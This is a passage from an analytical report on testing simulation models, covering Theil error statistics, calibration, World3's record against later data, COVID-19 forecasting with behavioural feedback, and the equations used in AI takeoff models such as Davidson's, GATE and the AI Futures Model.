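| Reversed model | 14, 16, 10, 12 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

For the steep model, the errors are −2, −2, 4 and 4, and their squares average 10. The model's mean is 14 and the record's is 13, so bias contributes 1. The standard deviations are 4.47 and 2.24, so unequal variation contributes the square of their difference, which is 5. The correlation is 0.8, so the last term is 2 × (1 − 0.8) × 4.47 × 2.24, or 4. Unequal variation accounts for half of the mean squared error, which suggests a problem in whatever drives the model's growth.

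Sterman usually treats error in the last term, unequal covariation, as harmless because it tends to come from noise or from short cycles that the model leaves out on purpose. This reading assumes that the model has the trend right. All of the reversed model's error is unequal covariation, yet its output falls while the record rises, so the shares alone can mislead. Sterman adds that nothing replaces plotting the simulated and recorded series side by side.

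In Sterman's own model of energy and the American economy, private investment was off by 11.7 per cent. Nearly 90 per cent of the squared error was unequal covariation, because real investment follows the business cycle and the model had no business cycle. Net energy consumption was off by 9.7 per cent, and almost two-thirds of its squared error was unequal variation. This revealed a wrong functional form. The model assumed that a constant 80 per cent of primary energy survived conversion and distribution, while the real figure fell from 88 per cent in 1950 to 70 per cent in 1977. Sterman kept the constant because the model was for comparing policies, not forecasting. That is reasonable for most policies, but less so for one that affects electricity generation, where most of the growing losses arose.

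The statistics also lose their value as a test once a modeller calibrates the model to improve them. The Millennium Institute's *Calibration and Validation* describes using Theil's shares to guide the calibration of a policy model, to reduce bias and unequal variation. This is a sensible way to tune a model for long-term trends, but low bias afterwards is no longer evidence for the equations.

Takeoff models are harder still to test by comparing their behaviour with data. Barlas's six-step procedure compares trends, periods, averages, variations, time lags and an overall discrepancy, but it needs behaviour that settles into a steady pattern. For a single S-shaped rise or a boom followed by a bust, Barlas thinks standard statistics are practically useless and recommends comparing visible features, such as the height of a peak. A takeoff would happen only once, and its peak is not in the data,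 so the model's peak can't be compared with a real one.

### Calibration and held-back data

Calibration normally comes before testing, but Oliva argued in 2003 that it can be a stringent test of the link between a model's structure and its behaviour. The modeller has to keep the equations fixed and search for the parameter values that best match the data, using only values that outside evidence makes plausible. If even the best match is poor, something is wrong with the equations. Without limits on the parameters, wrong equations may still fit the data.

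That risk is smaller when the modeller calibrates one piece at a time, because any mismatch then shows up in the piece that caused it. Oliva's *Formalization of Model Partition Heuristics through Graph Theory* recommends this approach. Barlas's model with permanent immunity passed when tested as a whole because its population growth could compensate. If the modeller had first fitted births and deaths to population records, population growth could not have compensated, and the outbreaks would probably have died away.

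An out-of-sample test compares a model's predictions with a part of the record, usually the latest, that was not used to set its parameters. Sterman notes that when a model is tested on the data used to set its parameters, success is weaker evidence for it than success on new data, but failure is stronger evidence against it, because the parameters were set with those data. Sterman also argues that the whole record can be used for out-of-sample testing if a system-dynamics model's parameters come from surveys, engineering data and interviews.

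A model's match with past data seems to be weaker evidence for its equations when the modeller already knew the data. The physicist Steven Weinberg, in a passage that opens the philosopher Deborah Mayo's *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* (1996), explains that people distrust such a match because the theory's author may have adjusted the theory to produce it. Einstein could not have adjusted his theory to match the sun's bending of starlight, because he did not know how large the effect would be. But anyone modelling American energy around 1980 knew about the oil shocks, and that knowledge could have shaped the equations even if they were never statistically fitted to the data.

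Larson (1983), in *Summary statistics and forecasting performance*, showed by example that the economic model with better in-sample summary statistics need not forecast best out of sample. A model that passes a test on held-back data can also fail later. As Lewandowski (1981) points out in *Issues in Model Validation*, a factor missing from the model may start to matter only in the forecast period. World3, the 1972 model of resource limits, is one of the few models old enough to test against decades of later data.

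### The price of a parameter

Extra parameters nearly always improve a fit, so statisticians charge for them. The best-known charge comes from Hirotugu Akaike. For a curve with k parameters fitted to n points with normally distributed errors, his criterion is

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

where RSS is the sum of squared errors and a lower score is better. Take the 11 time horizons to which titotal fitted curves. An exponential has two parameters and the superexponential has three. To earn its extra parameter, the superexponential must cut the squared error by 17 per cent, and the usual correction for small samples raises this to 38 per cent.

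This penalty usefully discourages adding curvature to a model fitted to 11 points. But it is the same for the fitted superexponential and quadexp, so the criterion favours whichever of the two fits slightly better. *How to Fix Statistical Hypothesis Testing*, by the statistician Brian Dennis, builds on Akaike's work to develop a comparison that can also give an inconclusive result, which would be the right one here.

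### What the data cannot single out

Identifiability is the question of whether the available data can single out one parameter value, or one functional form, among its rivals. Sometimes the equations themselves prevent it. In Barlas's epidemic,

new infections = infections per contact × contact fraction × susceptible people × contagious people

Doubling the infections per contact and halving the contact fraction doesn't change any run of the model, so even a long, perfect record of case counts can determine only the product of the two. A modeller who needs them separately, perhaps to compare masks with school closures, has to measure contacts directly.

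In other cases, the data could in principle distinguish between rival equations, but they cover too short a period or are too noisy or too uniform. For example, when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grow in step, their effects are hard to tell apart. A single year in which they grew at different rates might reveal more than many additional years of growth in step.

Modellers can check for both problems before using real data. They choose some parameter values, use the model to generate an artificial record with realistic noise and length, and try to recover the values from it. If quite different values fit the artificial record equally well, an estimate from the real one deserves little trust. The check assumes that the equations are right, so it doesn't show whether other equations would fit equally well unless the modeller fits those to the artificial record too.

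### Curves drawn by hand

For many relations in system dynamics, the modeller draws a curve or types in a few points instead of writing a formula, and the software reads values off the curve. Modellers call this a graphical function, lookup or table function. *Defining graphical functions*, a manual from the leading software maker isee systems, describes it as "a sketch of a relationship". One of Barlas's flawed models used nine typed points to link the rate of infection to the contagious share of the population.

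A sketched curve reflects how little the modeller knows, but it is hard to test because most sensitivity methods, including those that divide the output's variance among the inputs, vary numbers rather than shapes. In 2010, John Hearne proposed multiplying the curve by a triangular function. The multiplier is 1 at both ends of the curve's range and rises to 1 + m at some point p in between. With m = 0.5, for example, the curve rises by half at p and by less on either side. Because m and p describe a family of shapes, an optimiser can search for the smallest distortion that overturns a result.

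Eker, Slinger and Yucel, in *Investigating an automated method for the sensitivity analysis of functions*, tried this on an epidemic in a town of 10,000. Their curve gave the share of susceptible people who become infected for each infected share of the population, and it was close to a straight line from 0 to 1. In the original run, infections peaked at about 1,200. They looked for distortions that would produce three other outcomes:

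- For a peak above 3,000, the curve had to be up to 69 per cent higher, with the largest increase at the lower end.
- For a peak above 6,000, no acceptable distortion was enough. The optimiser succeeded only with infection rates above 100 per cent.
- For more than 9,900 people to escape infection for a year, the curve had to be up to 41 per cent lower, again mostly at the lower end.

In the last result, the change lowers the curve from 0.09 to about 0.06 when a tenth of the town is infected, which is hardly visible in a sketch running from 0 to 1. But it determines whether there is an epidemic, because a disease spreads only if the first few cases each infect more than one other person, and that depends on the curve's slope near zero.

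In the run that peaked just above 3,000, the infected share never passed 0.3, so the part of the curve that the modeller had drawn above that value had no effect. No record of such an epidemic could confirm or refute that part, however well the whole model fits. The same is true of any equation in a takeoff model that describes AI systems more capable than today's.

A single triangle cannot raise one part of a curve while lowering another, so Eker and colleagues added triangles with two peaks and movable ends. The additions made little difference in this small model. In the published version, Yucel, Eker and colleagues (2014) judged the method easy to apply and efficient, though the modeller still needs better control over the distortions.

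### Is validity a matter of confidence?

Modellers have argued since the 1960s about what these tests can establish. In Lane's history, Thomas Naylor and J. M. Finger wanted models to be judged ultimately by their predictions in 1967, and a year later George Fishman and Philip Kiviat held that nobody can validate a model of a hypothetical system. If they were right, nobody could validate most of a takeoff model. In 1980 the statistician Arnold Zellner urged Forrester to use formal statistical inference. Sterman agreed in part, because informal comparisons looked sloppy to economists and good models lost their audience as a result.

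Barlas and Stanley Carpenter took the opposite view in 1990, arguing that every model reflects its maker's outlook and that models are more or less useful, not true or false. For them, validity means justified confidence that a model suits its purpose, and people reach that confidence through a long discussion, with statistics as only one part of it.

Barlas has three objections to significance tests. They usually assume independent observations, but each value in a simulation depends on the one before. The customary 5 per cent threshold is unrelated to the model's purpose. Finally, the hypothesis under test is that the model and reality agree, so a model passes the test when no difference is found, which is most likely when data are few and noisy. Sterman adds that, in experiments with artificial data, moderate measurement error was enough to make real relationships look insignificant.

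These are good objections to applying significance tests mechanically, but not to numerical tests in general. The last objection is especially relevant to AI, where records are short. Barlas's own procedure rejects a model's timing when a difference exceeds two standard errors, which is close to the 5 per cent rule. In practice the two camps differ less than their philosophies suggest, although Featherston and Doolan found in *A Critical Review of the Criticisms of System Dynamics* that the field still disagreed about the role of historical data.

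The weakness of the confidence view is that modellers can excuse any failure afterwards by appealing to the model's purpose. If a model predicts an impossible flow into a bucket, the modeller can reply that it was only meant for glasses. This may be true, but it is much more convincing if the modeller said so before anyone mentioned buckets. Users can also be confident in a bad model. A stated purpose helps when it specifies in advance which errors would matter and how large they are allowed to be.

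A model's purpose can also make the standard stricter. In the later lecture slides *Credibility, validity and testing of Dynamic Simulation Models*, Barlas judges forecasting models by their fit to data and causal policy models by the adequacy of their relations. Takeoff models forecast dates and explain them causally, so they have to meet both standards.

### Tests a model can fail

A test is informative only if some possible result would count against the model. These have one:

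| Test | The model fails if |
|---|---|
| Units | An equation balances only with an invented constant |
| Known mechanism | An equation contradicts something already established |
| Parameter meaning | The model needs a value that outside measurements exclude |
| Extreme conditions | The run produces something impossible |
| Modified behaviour | The real system changed and the model, given the same change, behaves differently |
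| Calibration of one part | No plausible values reproduce that part's record |
| Out-of-sample data | The errors exceed a limit set beforehand, or a simple trend line does better |
| Recovery from artificial data | Very different values or curves fit equally well, in which case the estimate fails even if the model is right |

Modellers often offer the following as support too, but a model with the wrong equations can hardly fail them:

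- a close fit after free adjustment of many parameters to the same data
- a significance test that finds no difference in a short, noisy record
- a narrow spread of Monte Carlo runs that all use the same equations
- agreement with another model that shares the doubtful equation
- the confidence of the people who built it
- a purpose chosen after the errors were known

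## How have earlier policy simulations fared against later data?

World3 is the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues. They built it at MIT from World2, a smaller model that Forrester had published the year before. World3 links population, industry, farming, pollution and non-renewable resources, and runs from 1900 to 2100. The modellers chose its parameters to roughly reproduce historical trends up to 1970. In their "standard run", which assumes that people keep behaving as they did in that period, industry and population grow into the twenty-first century and then fall steeply. Turner (2008) points out in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* that the world economy is still growing in 2000 in all of the book's scenarios, contrary to the critics who have often claimed that it predicted collapse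 before then.

### Flat, then steep

The modellers entered many of World3's relations as table functions, the hand-drawn curves described in the previous section. One of them gives the share of industrial capital used to extract resources. The share stays at 5 per cent until about half of the original resources are gone, then reaches 50 per cent when 30 per cent of the resources remain and 60 per cent when a quarter remain. The modellers had some data for this curve, such as the cost of looking for oil in the United States.

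A simplified version of the capital equation shows how the curve ends growth:

yearly growth of industrial capital = s(1 − f)/v − 1/L

Here f is the share read off the curve, s is the fraction of industrial output reinvested in industry, v is the capital needed for one unit of yearly output, and L is the lifetime of capital in years. In the standard run v is 3 and L is 14. Consumption takes 43 per cent of output, and if farming and services take another 22 per cent, s is 0.35. When f is 5 per cent, capital grows by 3.9 per cent a year. Growth stops when f reaches 39 per cent, and when f is 60 per cent, capital shrinks by 2.5 per cent a year. The decline therefore starts on the steep part of the curve, when between 30 and 50 per cent of the resources are left.

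The curve that links pollution to lifespan is also nearly flat at first. Pollution at two or three times its 1970 level shortens life by about 0.2 per cent. At 40 times the 1970 level, it shortens life by 10 per cent, and the damage accelerates from there.

### What the critics changed

William Nordhaus, who later built DICE, criticized World2 in a 1973 paper, *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*. He objected that Forrester had taken none of the model's relationships from data. He also showed that the collapse depended on those relationships, because changing the assumptions about technology, substitution between resources or population growth changed the outcome dramatically. He noted, for example, that population growth in World2 rises with living standards, while in real countries it tends to fall.

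Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had isolated one link and compared it with data in which several influences change together. They argued that the model agreed with the data once the other influences were included. This answers the example well but the general complaint poorly, because a curve that holds only when everything else stays constant is harder to check against records, and Forrester had not checked it. After Nordhaus (1992) returned to the subject, Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, accuses him of again judging single equations without the feedback around them.

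A group at the University of Sussex went further in *Models of Doom* (1973), which American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* calls the most carefully argued rebuttal of *The Limits to Growth*. When the group let available resources and pollution control improve by a per cent or two every year, the model postponed the collapse indefinitely. *The Limits to Growth* had included a scenario with much better technology, but its improvements came as single steps. For example, pollution per unit of output fell to a quarter of its 1970 value, and farm yields doubled. If output grows by 4 per cent a year, total pollution returns to its earlier level 35 years after such a cut, while an improvement that compounds can keep pace with growth indefinitely. The two sides disagreed about the functional form of technological improvement, and neither had evidence that its form would hold for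 a century.

The group also changed the starting date and ran the model backwards, which did not work. Turner calls a backward run an unnecessary requirement, and he is right for this kind of model. Suppose nature absorbs half of a stock of pollution every ten years. A 1 per cent error in the stock then halves each decade in a forward run but doubles each decade in a backward run, reaching 128 per cent after 70 years. The backcast that exposed the bug in *AI 2027* was a fairer test because it only evaluated a formula at earlier dates and had no such errors to amplify.

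In 1976 Vermeulen and de Jongh reported that changing three parameters by 10 per cent each, from 1975 onwards, averted the population collapse. *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019) identifies the three as the capital needed per unit of output, the share of output consumed and the lifetime of capital. In the growth equation above, raising the first two and lowering the third by that much cuts growth from 3.9 per cent to 0.9 per cent, because growth is a small difference between two large numbers. World population was then growing by about 2 per cent a year, so industrial output per person would stop rising.

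Turner repeated the experiment and found that output per person did stay level for decades but then collapsed. That weakens the critics' conclusion, though a delay of decades matters to anyone using the model to decide when to act. One of the World3 modellers, quoted by EncycloReader, later described some of the parameters as "pure guesses" and listed the constant capital-output ratio, v in the equation, among the most dubious assumptions.

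Heath and colleagues then varied all the parameters together in a million runs. Population varied widely, with a standard deviation equal to 43 per cent of its average, yet most runs still rose and fell like the standard run. They also varied the table functions, but each draw moved a whole curve up or down, so the bend in the extraction curve stayed in about the same place in every run.

Turner moved the bend in the extraction-cost curve, holding costs near their current level until only about a tenth of the resources remained, to represent better methods of producing oil and gas from difficult sources. In the simulation, growth resumed and the collapse came one or two decades later, but it was steeper. The shape of the curve thus controls when the collapse comes and how fast it is, but the collapse still happens as long as resources are finite, industry depends on them and extraction ends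 up taking nearly all the capital.

### Forty years on the flat part

In a 2008 paper, Turner compared three of the 1972 scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000, which the modellers had not used for calibration. The scenarios were the standard run, one with much better technology, and a "stabilised world" in which people also choose smaller families and fewer goods. He compared eight variables: population, birth rate, death rate, food, services and industrial output per person, remaining resources, and pollution. For each, he measured the gap in 2000, the gap in the rate of change, and the root-mean-square error over the period divided by the average of the data.

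The standard run did best overall, with an error below 20 per cent for every variable except the death rate. Its industrial output per person was within 15 per cent of the data in 2000. Its population matched closely, but only because the model's birth and death rates were both too high and the errors cancelled. The technology scenario matched population even better.

Turner argues that a serious flaw in one part of World3 would have spread to the others and spoilt the match. But the birth and death rates show how a flaw can fail to spread, as did Barlas's imaginary epidemic under controlled conditions. More important, the data came from the flat parts of the curves that cause the collapse. Turner estimated that 76 to 91 per cent of the world's original energy resources were left in 2000, and the extraction curve stays at 5 per cent across that whole range. He measured pollution by the carbon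 dioxide added to the air since 1900, which stood at 2.7 times its 1970 level. The lifespan curve has hardly begun to move at that level.

If either curve were replaced with a flat line, the model's output for 1970 to 2000 would barely change, but its output for 2050 would be very different. So the good match supports World3's account of how population and industry grew, but gives almost no support to its account of how they will shrink. Turner accepts part of this, writing that full confirmation would require either the collapse itself or an independent judgement that the thresholds and damage curves are accurate.

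His 2014 update attempts such a judgement for the extraction curve, and this is the most useful part of the paper. Energy analysts estimate the energy return on investment, the energy produced for each unit of energy spent on producing it. If machinery uses about as much energy in the resource sector as elsewhere, the share of capital in that sector is roughly

f ≈ 1 / energy return

Estimates of oil's energy return lay between 10 and 20, which gives an f of 5 to 10 per cent. Turner assumed that about half of the conventional oil was gone, and World3's curve has similar values at that point. This comparison tests the equation itself against data from outside the model, but only where the curve starts to bend. For capital to stop growing in the simplified equation, f must reach 39 per cent, which means an energy return of about 2.6. The estimates for oil were four to eight times as high, and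 they are of little use for judging an economy that can switch to other sources.

The update also extended the comparison to 2010 and again found that the standard run fit the data best. Turner reads that run as showing industrial output per person starting to fall steeply in about 2015, the death rate rising from 2020 and population declining from about 2030. He asked whether the 2008 financial crisis might be an early sign of this decline. His industrial data ended in 2007, so they could show growth slowing but not a peak.

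### When the scenarios began to part

*Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2020) compared newer data with the 2004 version of World3. Herrington added two variables, human welfare and ecological footprint, and a scenario with twice the resources, in which pollution rather than scarcity causes the collapse. She used Turner's error measures and counted how often each scenario came closest to the data. The technology scenario scored 7, doubled resources 6, the standard run 4 and the stabilised world 3. For two variables, no scenario was close enough to count. The scores add up to more than ten because Herrington counted ties for every scenario involved.

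One of the two best-fitting scenarios ends in a moderate decline and the other in a collapse. Herrington says they hardly differ before 2020, so the data could not distinguish between them. Even for remaining resources, the gaps between model and data were practically the same in all four scenarios.

Her figures are more informative about direction than level. She reports the gap between the model's latest five-year change and the real one, as a percentage of the real one. Adding 100 per cent gives the ratio of the model's change to the real change. A ratio of 1 means the two changes match, 0 means the model's value did not change, and a negative ratio means it moved in the wrong direction.

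| | Standard run | Doubled resources | Technology | Stabilised world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population, gap in level | −6% | −5% | −5% | −11% |
| Food per person, gap in level | −15% | −14% | −12% | −10% |
| Food per person, change per unit of real change | −2.4 | −1.8 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| Industrial output per person, gap in level (two data series) | −11%, 3% | −7%, 13% | −6%, 13% | −9%, 2% |
| Industrial output per person, change per unit of real change | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 1.1 | 0.4, 1.1 | −0.1, 0.1 |

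The gaps between simulated and real levels are all within Turner's 20 per cent limit. But food per person was falling in every scenario while the real food supply was still rising. The real rise was small, which Herrington notes exaggerates the size of these ratios, but this does not affect their sign. Industrial output per person had almost stopped growing in the standard run, but not in reality. Because a level reflects decades of accumulated growth, a simulated level can stay close to the real one for years after the model gets the direction of change wrong. The first data from around the point where the simulated curves bend therefore count against the standard run, at least on timing.

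Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, report evidence for the same conclusion, though they don't quite draw it. They found that growth in the world's index of industrial production had slowed but saw no visible turning point, some years after Turner's date for the start of the steep fall. They also mention that the death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964. The timing matches the standard run, but the cause was a pandemic, which World3 does not include.

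As defenders can point out, *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned readers not to take its dates literally, and a later collapse would still fit the general idea of overshoot. But if the date of collapse can always move, no data from a growing economy can count against the model.

### Refitting 35 parameters

Nebel and colleagues also used a search program to adjust 35 of World3's parameters and bring the model closer to eight data series, most covering the past 50 years. The weighted error fell from 0.332 for the standard run to 0.272. The fit improved most for industrial output and pollution, and got worse for food, resources and human welfare. In the refitted run, scarce resources still cause collapse between 2024 and 2030, and the pollution peak moves back by about 50 years.

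Some of the new values are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75 per cent to 102 per cent, which is impossible. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116. When a search produces values like these, probably either an equation is wrong or a data series does not measure what the model's variable stands for. Nebel and colleagues suspect the data series in the case of pollution, because they used carbon dioxide alone.

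The search also did not determine the original stock of resources, the parameter that matters most for whether scarcity or pollution comes first in a collapse. Starting from the standard run's value, the search ended slightly below it. Starting from double that value, it ended between the standard and doubled values, with a slightly lower error. The best results from different starting points had similar errors, so the data do not identify this parameter.

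Turner observed that the series for 1970 to 2000 are smooth and bend only one way, roughly like quadratic curves. Three numbers describe such a curve, so eight series provide about 24 independent numbers, however many yearly values they contain. That is fewer than the 35 parameters that Nebel and colleagues adjusted. Their series are longer and bumpier, but most of the bumps come from events such as the financial crisis, which World3 cannot reproduce.

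They also warn that the links in World3 are valid only while the curves are rising, because people would reorganise their economies during a collapse. If so, the refitted model can indicate that growth is under strain, but the refitting does not support its projection of a collapse.

Jochaud Du Plessix, Fenet and Longaretti (2021), in *Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model*, ask how to validate a model that has only one history to match and whose main predicted events lie in the future. There may be no good way to validate World3 before those events. Epidemic models are easier to test because epidemics rise and fall within months and occur in many places.

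### COVID-19 and the missing loop

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected weekly forecasts of deaths from dozens of teams. Their models varied widely. Some simulated how the virus passes from person to person, while others only extended patterns in the data. Hazhir Rahmandad, Ran Xu and Navid Ghaffarzadegan used these forecasts in *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (2022) to find out which model features were associated with accuracy at longer range.

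Three features distinguished the better models. They represented transmission rather than extrapolating the epidemic curve, and they let people's behaviour respond to the state of the epidemic. Before each forecast, their builders also reset the current number of infected people to match the latest data, so that past random errors did not carry forward.

The authors then built a very small model with all of these features, called SEIRb. People move from susceptible to exposed, infectious and removed, as in a textbook epidemic model. The "b" stands for behaviour, because people see more danger and cut their contacts when deaths rise, then relax when deaths fall. SEIRb gave informative forecasts up to 20 weeks ahead and was about as accurate as the best models in the CDC's archive, many of which were far more elaborate.

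A worked example shows how much this loop can matter. Suppose that each infected person would infect three others if nobody took precautions, and that 0.6 per cent of infected people die. Without any change in behaviour, the textbook equations have 94 per cent of people catching the virus, and about 5,600 people per million die. Now let d be daily deaths per million, and let the number whom each person infects be

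R = 3 / (1 + kd)

The parameter k measures how strongly people react to deaths. People become more careful as deaths rise, which happens when R is above 1, and relax as deaths fall, which happens when R is below 1. The epidemic therefore settles where R = 1, at d = 2/k deaths per million a day. With k = 1, that is 2 deaths per million a day, or 730 per million in a year. Only about 12 per cent of people would have caught the virus by then, so immunity would not change the figure much.

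In this case, including the reaction matters much more than getting its shape right. The formula R = 3 × 2^(−d) also halves transmission at one death per million a day, but with it deaths settle at 1.6 per million a day, or about 580 per million in a year. Choosing between the two curves changes the toll by a fifth, while leaving out the reaction multiplies it by eight or ten, depending on the curve.

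Real epidemics came in waves because deaths follow infections by several weeks. People react to outdated information about the danger, so they start precautions too late and end them too early. A model that holds behaviour constant wrongly projects either that infections will rise until immunity stops them or that a lockdown's effect will last, which misses the next wave.

*A missing behavioural feedback in COVID-19 models is the key to several puzzles* (2022), a related article by the same three researchers, argues that the loop also explains why R stayed near 1 in so many countries with very different death rates. The example shows why, since R settles at 1 whatever the value of k, but deaths settle at 2/k. A population that reacts five times as strongly therefore has a fifth of the deaths.

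### Many short tests or one long one

The forecasts tested this loop in a way that no comparison has yet tested World3's extraction curve. Deaths rose and fell several times, so the data covered both sides of the turning points. The teams published their forecasts before the results came in, so they couldn't adjust them afterwards. The archive also held forecasts for the same weeks from models with many different structures, so a week that was hard to predict affected all of them. A model without the loop might miss one peak because of bad luck or an odd parameter value. But when models without the loop keep missing peaks in the same direction, in different places and different waves, their equations become the better explanation.

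The number of forecasts still overstates the amount of evidence, because a new variant or a cold winter affected many states at once and forecasts made a week apart share most of their data. The comparison is also only a correlation, since teams that modelled behaviour may have been more skilled in other ways. Updating a model every week can hide a mistake in its equations, at least in short-range forecasts. Longer forecasts are a better test of the equations because the effects of a mistake have had more time to build up.

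SEIRb is partly a response to the last two of these problems, because it builds the features into one simple model whose performance can be checked. But its structure was chosen after the first waves, when everyone already knew that deaths had risen and fallen repeatedly. Applying the same equations, unchanged, to a new epidemic would be a harder test.

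## Which equations drive AI takeoff models, and where do they come from?

Modellers of AI takeoff build their equations from economics, trends in AI and their own judgement. Three large models share most of their structure. Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model (2023) for Open Philanthropy. The research group Epoch AI followed with GATE (2025), which covers the wider economy in more detail. The AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model in December 2025 and revised it in August 2026.

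These models all build on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra used the human brain to guess how much computation it would take to train human-level AI, then estimated when growing budgets and improving algorithms would make that possible. She assumed that algorithms would improve at a steady rate regardless of what AI could do. In Davidson's model, AI does part of the research that makes algorithms more efficient, and the later models kept this reinforcing loop.

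### Inputs and effective compute

The loop needs two inputs, computing power C and human labour L. The AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, and Kwa's simpler model for METR both take these inputs from assumed schedules. In Kwa's model, the number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10 per cent a year, while computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards.

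In Davidson's model, spending on chips and research accelerates as human-level AI approaches. GATE also models AI earning money that investors put into more chip factories. In his review in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt judged that GATE handled this better than earlier models. The AI Futures Model leaves out the wider economy, so Lifland shortens its takeoff forecasts by hand.

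All three models then multiply computing power by the efficiency of algorithms, S, to get effective compute:

E = C × S

This implies that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, which one of Davidson's reviewers disputed.

### From effective compute to automated tasks

The next equation turns effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do. Davidson fixed two points on this curve. Davidson's best guess was that training an AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. Training an AI able to do a fifth of those tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, would take a ten-thousandth as many operations. The model interpolates between these points, and GATE takes the same approach.

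Davidson's evidence for the size of this gap is mixed. A human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's, which might correspond to ten times the training compute. This suggests a small gap. But language models seem likely to master some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less compute than others, and jobs probably differ more than benchmarks do.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's draft rates the problems with this evidence as severe. The gap runs from the useful job that is easiest for AI to the hardest, so the reviewer considers the distance from a beginner to a champion at Go a poor guide to it. The reviewer also argues that the benchmark figure is a lower bound, and that Davidson should use the largest of several lower bounds instead of averaging them. Davidson accepts part of this, noting that the brain comparisons put intelligence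 on a single scale and leave out the chance that AI masters some tasks long before others. Both corrections would tend to widen the gap, which slows takeoff in this model.

The AI Futures Model uses an S-curve instead. With f as the share of coding tasks automated,

f = c / (1 + (E₀/E)^v)

Here c is the curve's ceiling, E₀ is the effective compute at which f reaches half the ceiling, and v sets the steepness. Kwa's version has a ceiling of 100 per cent, so AI never quite automates everything. The AI Futures Model has a default ceiling of 105 per cent, so the curve reaches full automation at a finite level of effective compute. Kwa calls the 105 per cent figure "somewhat arbitrary". The project set the ceiling above 100 per cent because people would otherwise remain better at some coding tasks forever, which it finds unrealistic. This is a reasonable argument for exceeding 100 per cent, but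 it doesn't explain why the ceiling should be 105 rather than 101 or 110.

The ceiling became more important in August. The original model found the level for full automation by extending METR's time horizons, then fitted the S-curve to that level. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon full automation of coding requires, or how much the horizon trend bends. Kwa had made a similar complaint in February and suggested using uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up work. The project now prefers to fit the curve to today's coding uplift and its growth rate, and read off where the curve reaches 100 per cent.

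Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates can show what the ceiling does. They are an uplift of 2 today, with the gain above 1 doubling every five months. The 2 is itself a compromise between a METR trial that found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low, and a survey of Anthropic staff that averaged 4. Suppose that uplift equals 1/(1 − f) and that effective compute grows at a steady rate. Fitting the S-curve to those two estimates gives:

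| Ceiling | Automated today | After 12 months | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 84% | never |
| 101% | 50% | 84% | after 34 months |
| 105% | 50% | 86% | after 23 months |
| 110% | 50% | 87% | after 20 months |

After a year of further data, the four curves would still be only about three percentage points apart. The full model has other components that would change these dates, but it has the same difficulty near the top of the curve.

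Lifland and colleagues also tried a third method, which extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. They found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates for the automation of coding. This agreement supports their estimate of when coding will be automated, but it gives little support to the equations later in the chain, because all three methods share those equations.

### From tasks to research

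Suppose AI does the automated tasks almost instantly and people divide their time among the rest. If every task is essential and extra work on one cannot replace work on another, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Kwa uses this rule, known in computing as Amdahl's law. The AI Futures Model uses the economists' constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES. If G is the labour applied to each task,

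coding labour = (average of G^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With the default ρ of −2, the elasticity of substitution is one third, so tasks can replace each other only slightly. If the automated tasks used no resources, the speed-up would be (1 − f)^(−1.5). At 50 per cent automation, the speed-up would be 2.8, compared with 2 under Amdahl's law. At 90 per cent it would be 32 compared with 10, and at 99 per cent, 1,000 compared with 100. This slight substitution is hard to notice in today's offices, but it makes a tenfold difference near full automation. In actual runs, the AI's share of the work uses computing power, which keeps the speed-up below this limit.

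The model next raises coding labour to a power of about 0.5, because a hundred programmers working side by side do not finish a hundred times sooner. It then combines the result, written N, with computing power for experiments, K, in a second CES function:

X = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ)^(1/ρ)

X is the flow of experiments, and α is the weight on computing power. This ρ is about −0.15, which is close to zero. When ρ is zero, the function becomes a product of powers, known as Cobb-Douglas. Kwa uses the Cobb-Douglas form, but Lifland rejected it because unlimited computing power would then give unlimited progress even with a fixed staff.

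Modellers have disagreed about whether the equations should include experiments. The AI Futures Project describes experiment compute as an input to both Davidson's model and GATE. But the reviewer of Davidson's draft listed it as something to add, and Greenblatt couldn't find how GATE divides computing power between experiments and other uses. The model behind *AI 2027* left out experiment compute, and adding it was one of the changes that lengthened the AI Futures Project's forecasts, by about a year.

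### Diminishing returns

The research equation turns this effort into better algorithms. The AI Futures Model and Kwa's both use a form from the economist Charles Jones:

dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)

R is research effort, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as algorithms improve. Dividing by S gives the percentage growth rate, R × S^(−β). If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency needs 41 per cent more research effort than the last to happen in the same time. Kwa's range for β is 0.3 to 1. Davidson used the same family of equations, which economists call semi-endogenous growth models, for chips as well as software.

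*AI 2027* had no such term. In its model, AI that doubled the speed of research would permanently double the rate of progress. The project says it had not noticed this assumption, which it corrected in the AI Futures Model.

If AI raises research effort in proportion to S^m, the equation becomes dS/dt = S^(1 − β + m), which is the power law from the start of this report with p = 1 − β + m. Progress accelerates without further input if m is greater than β.

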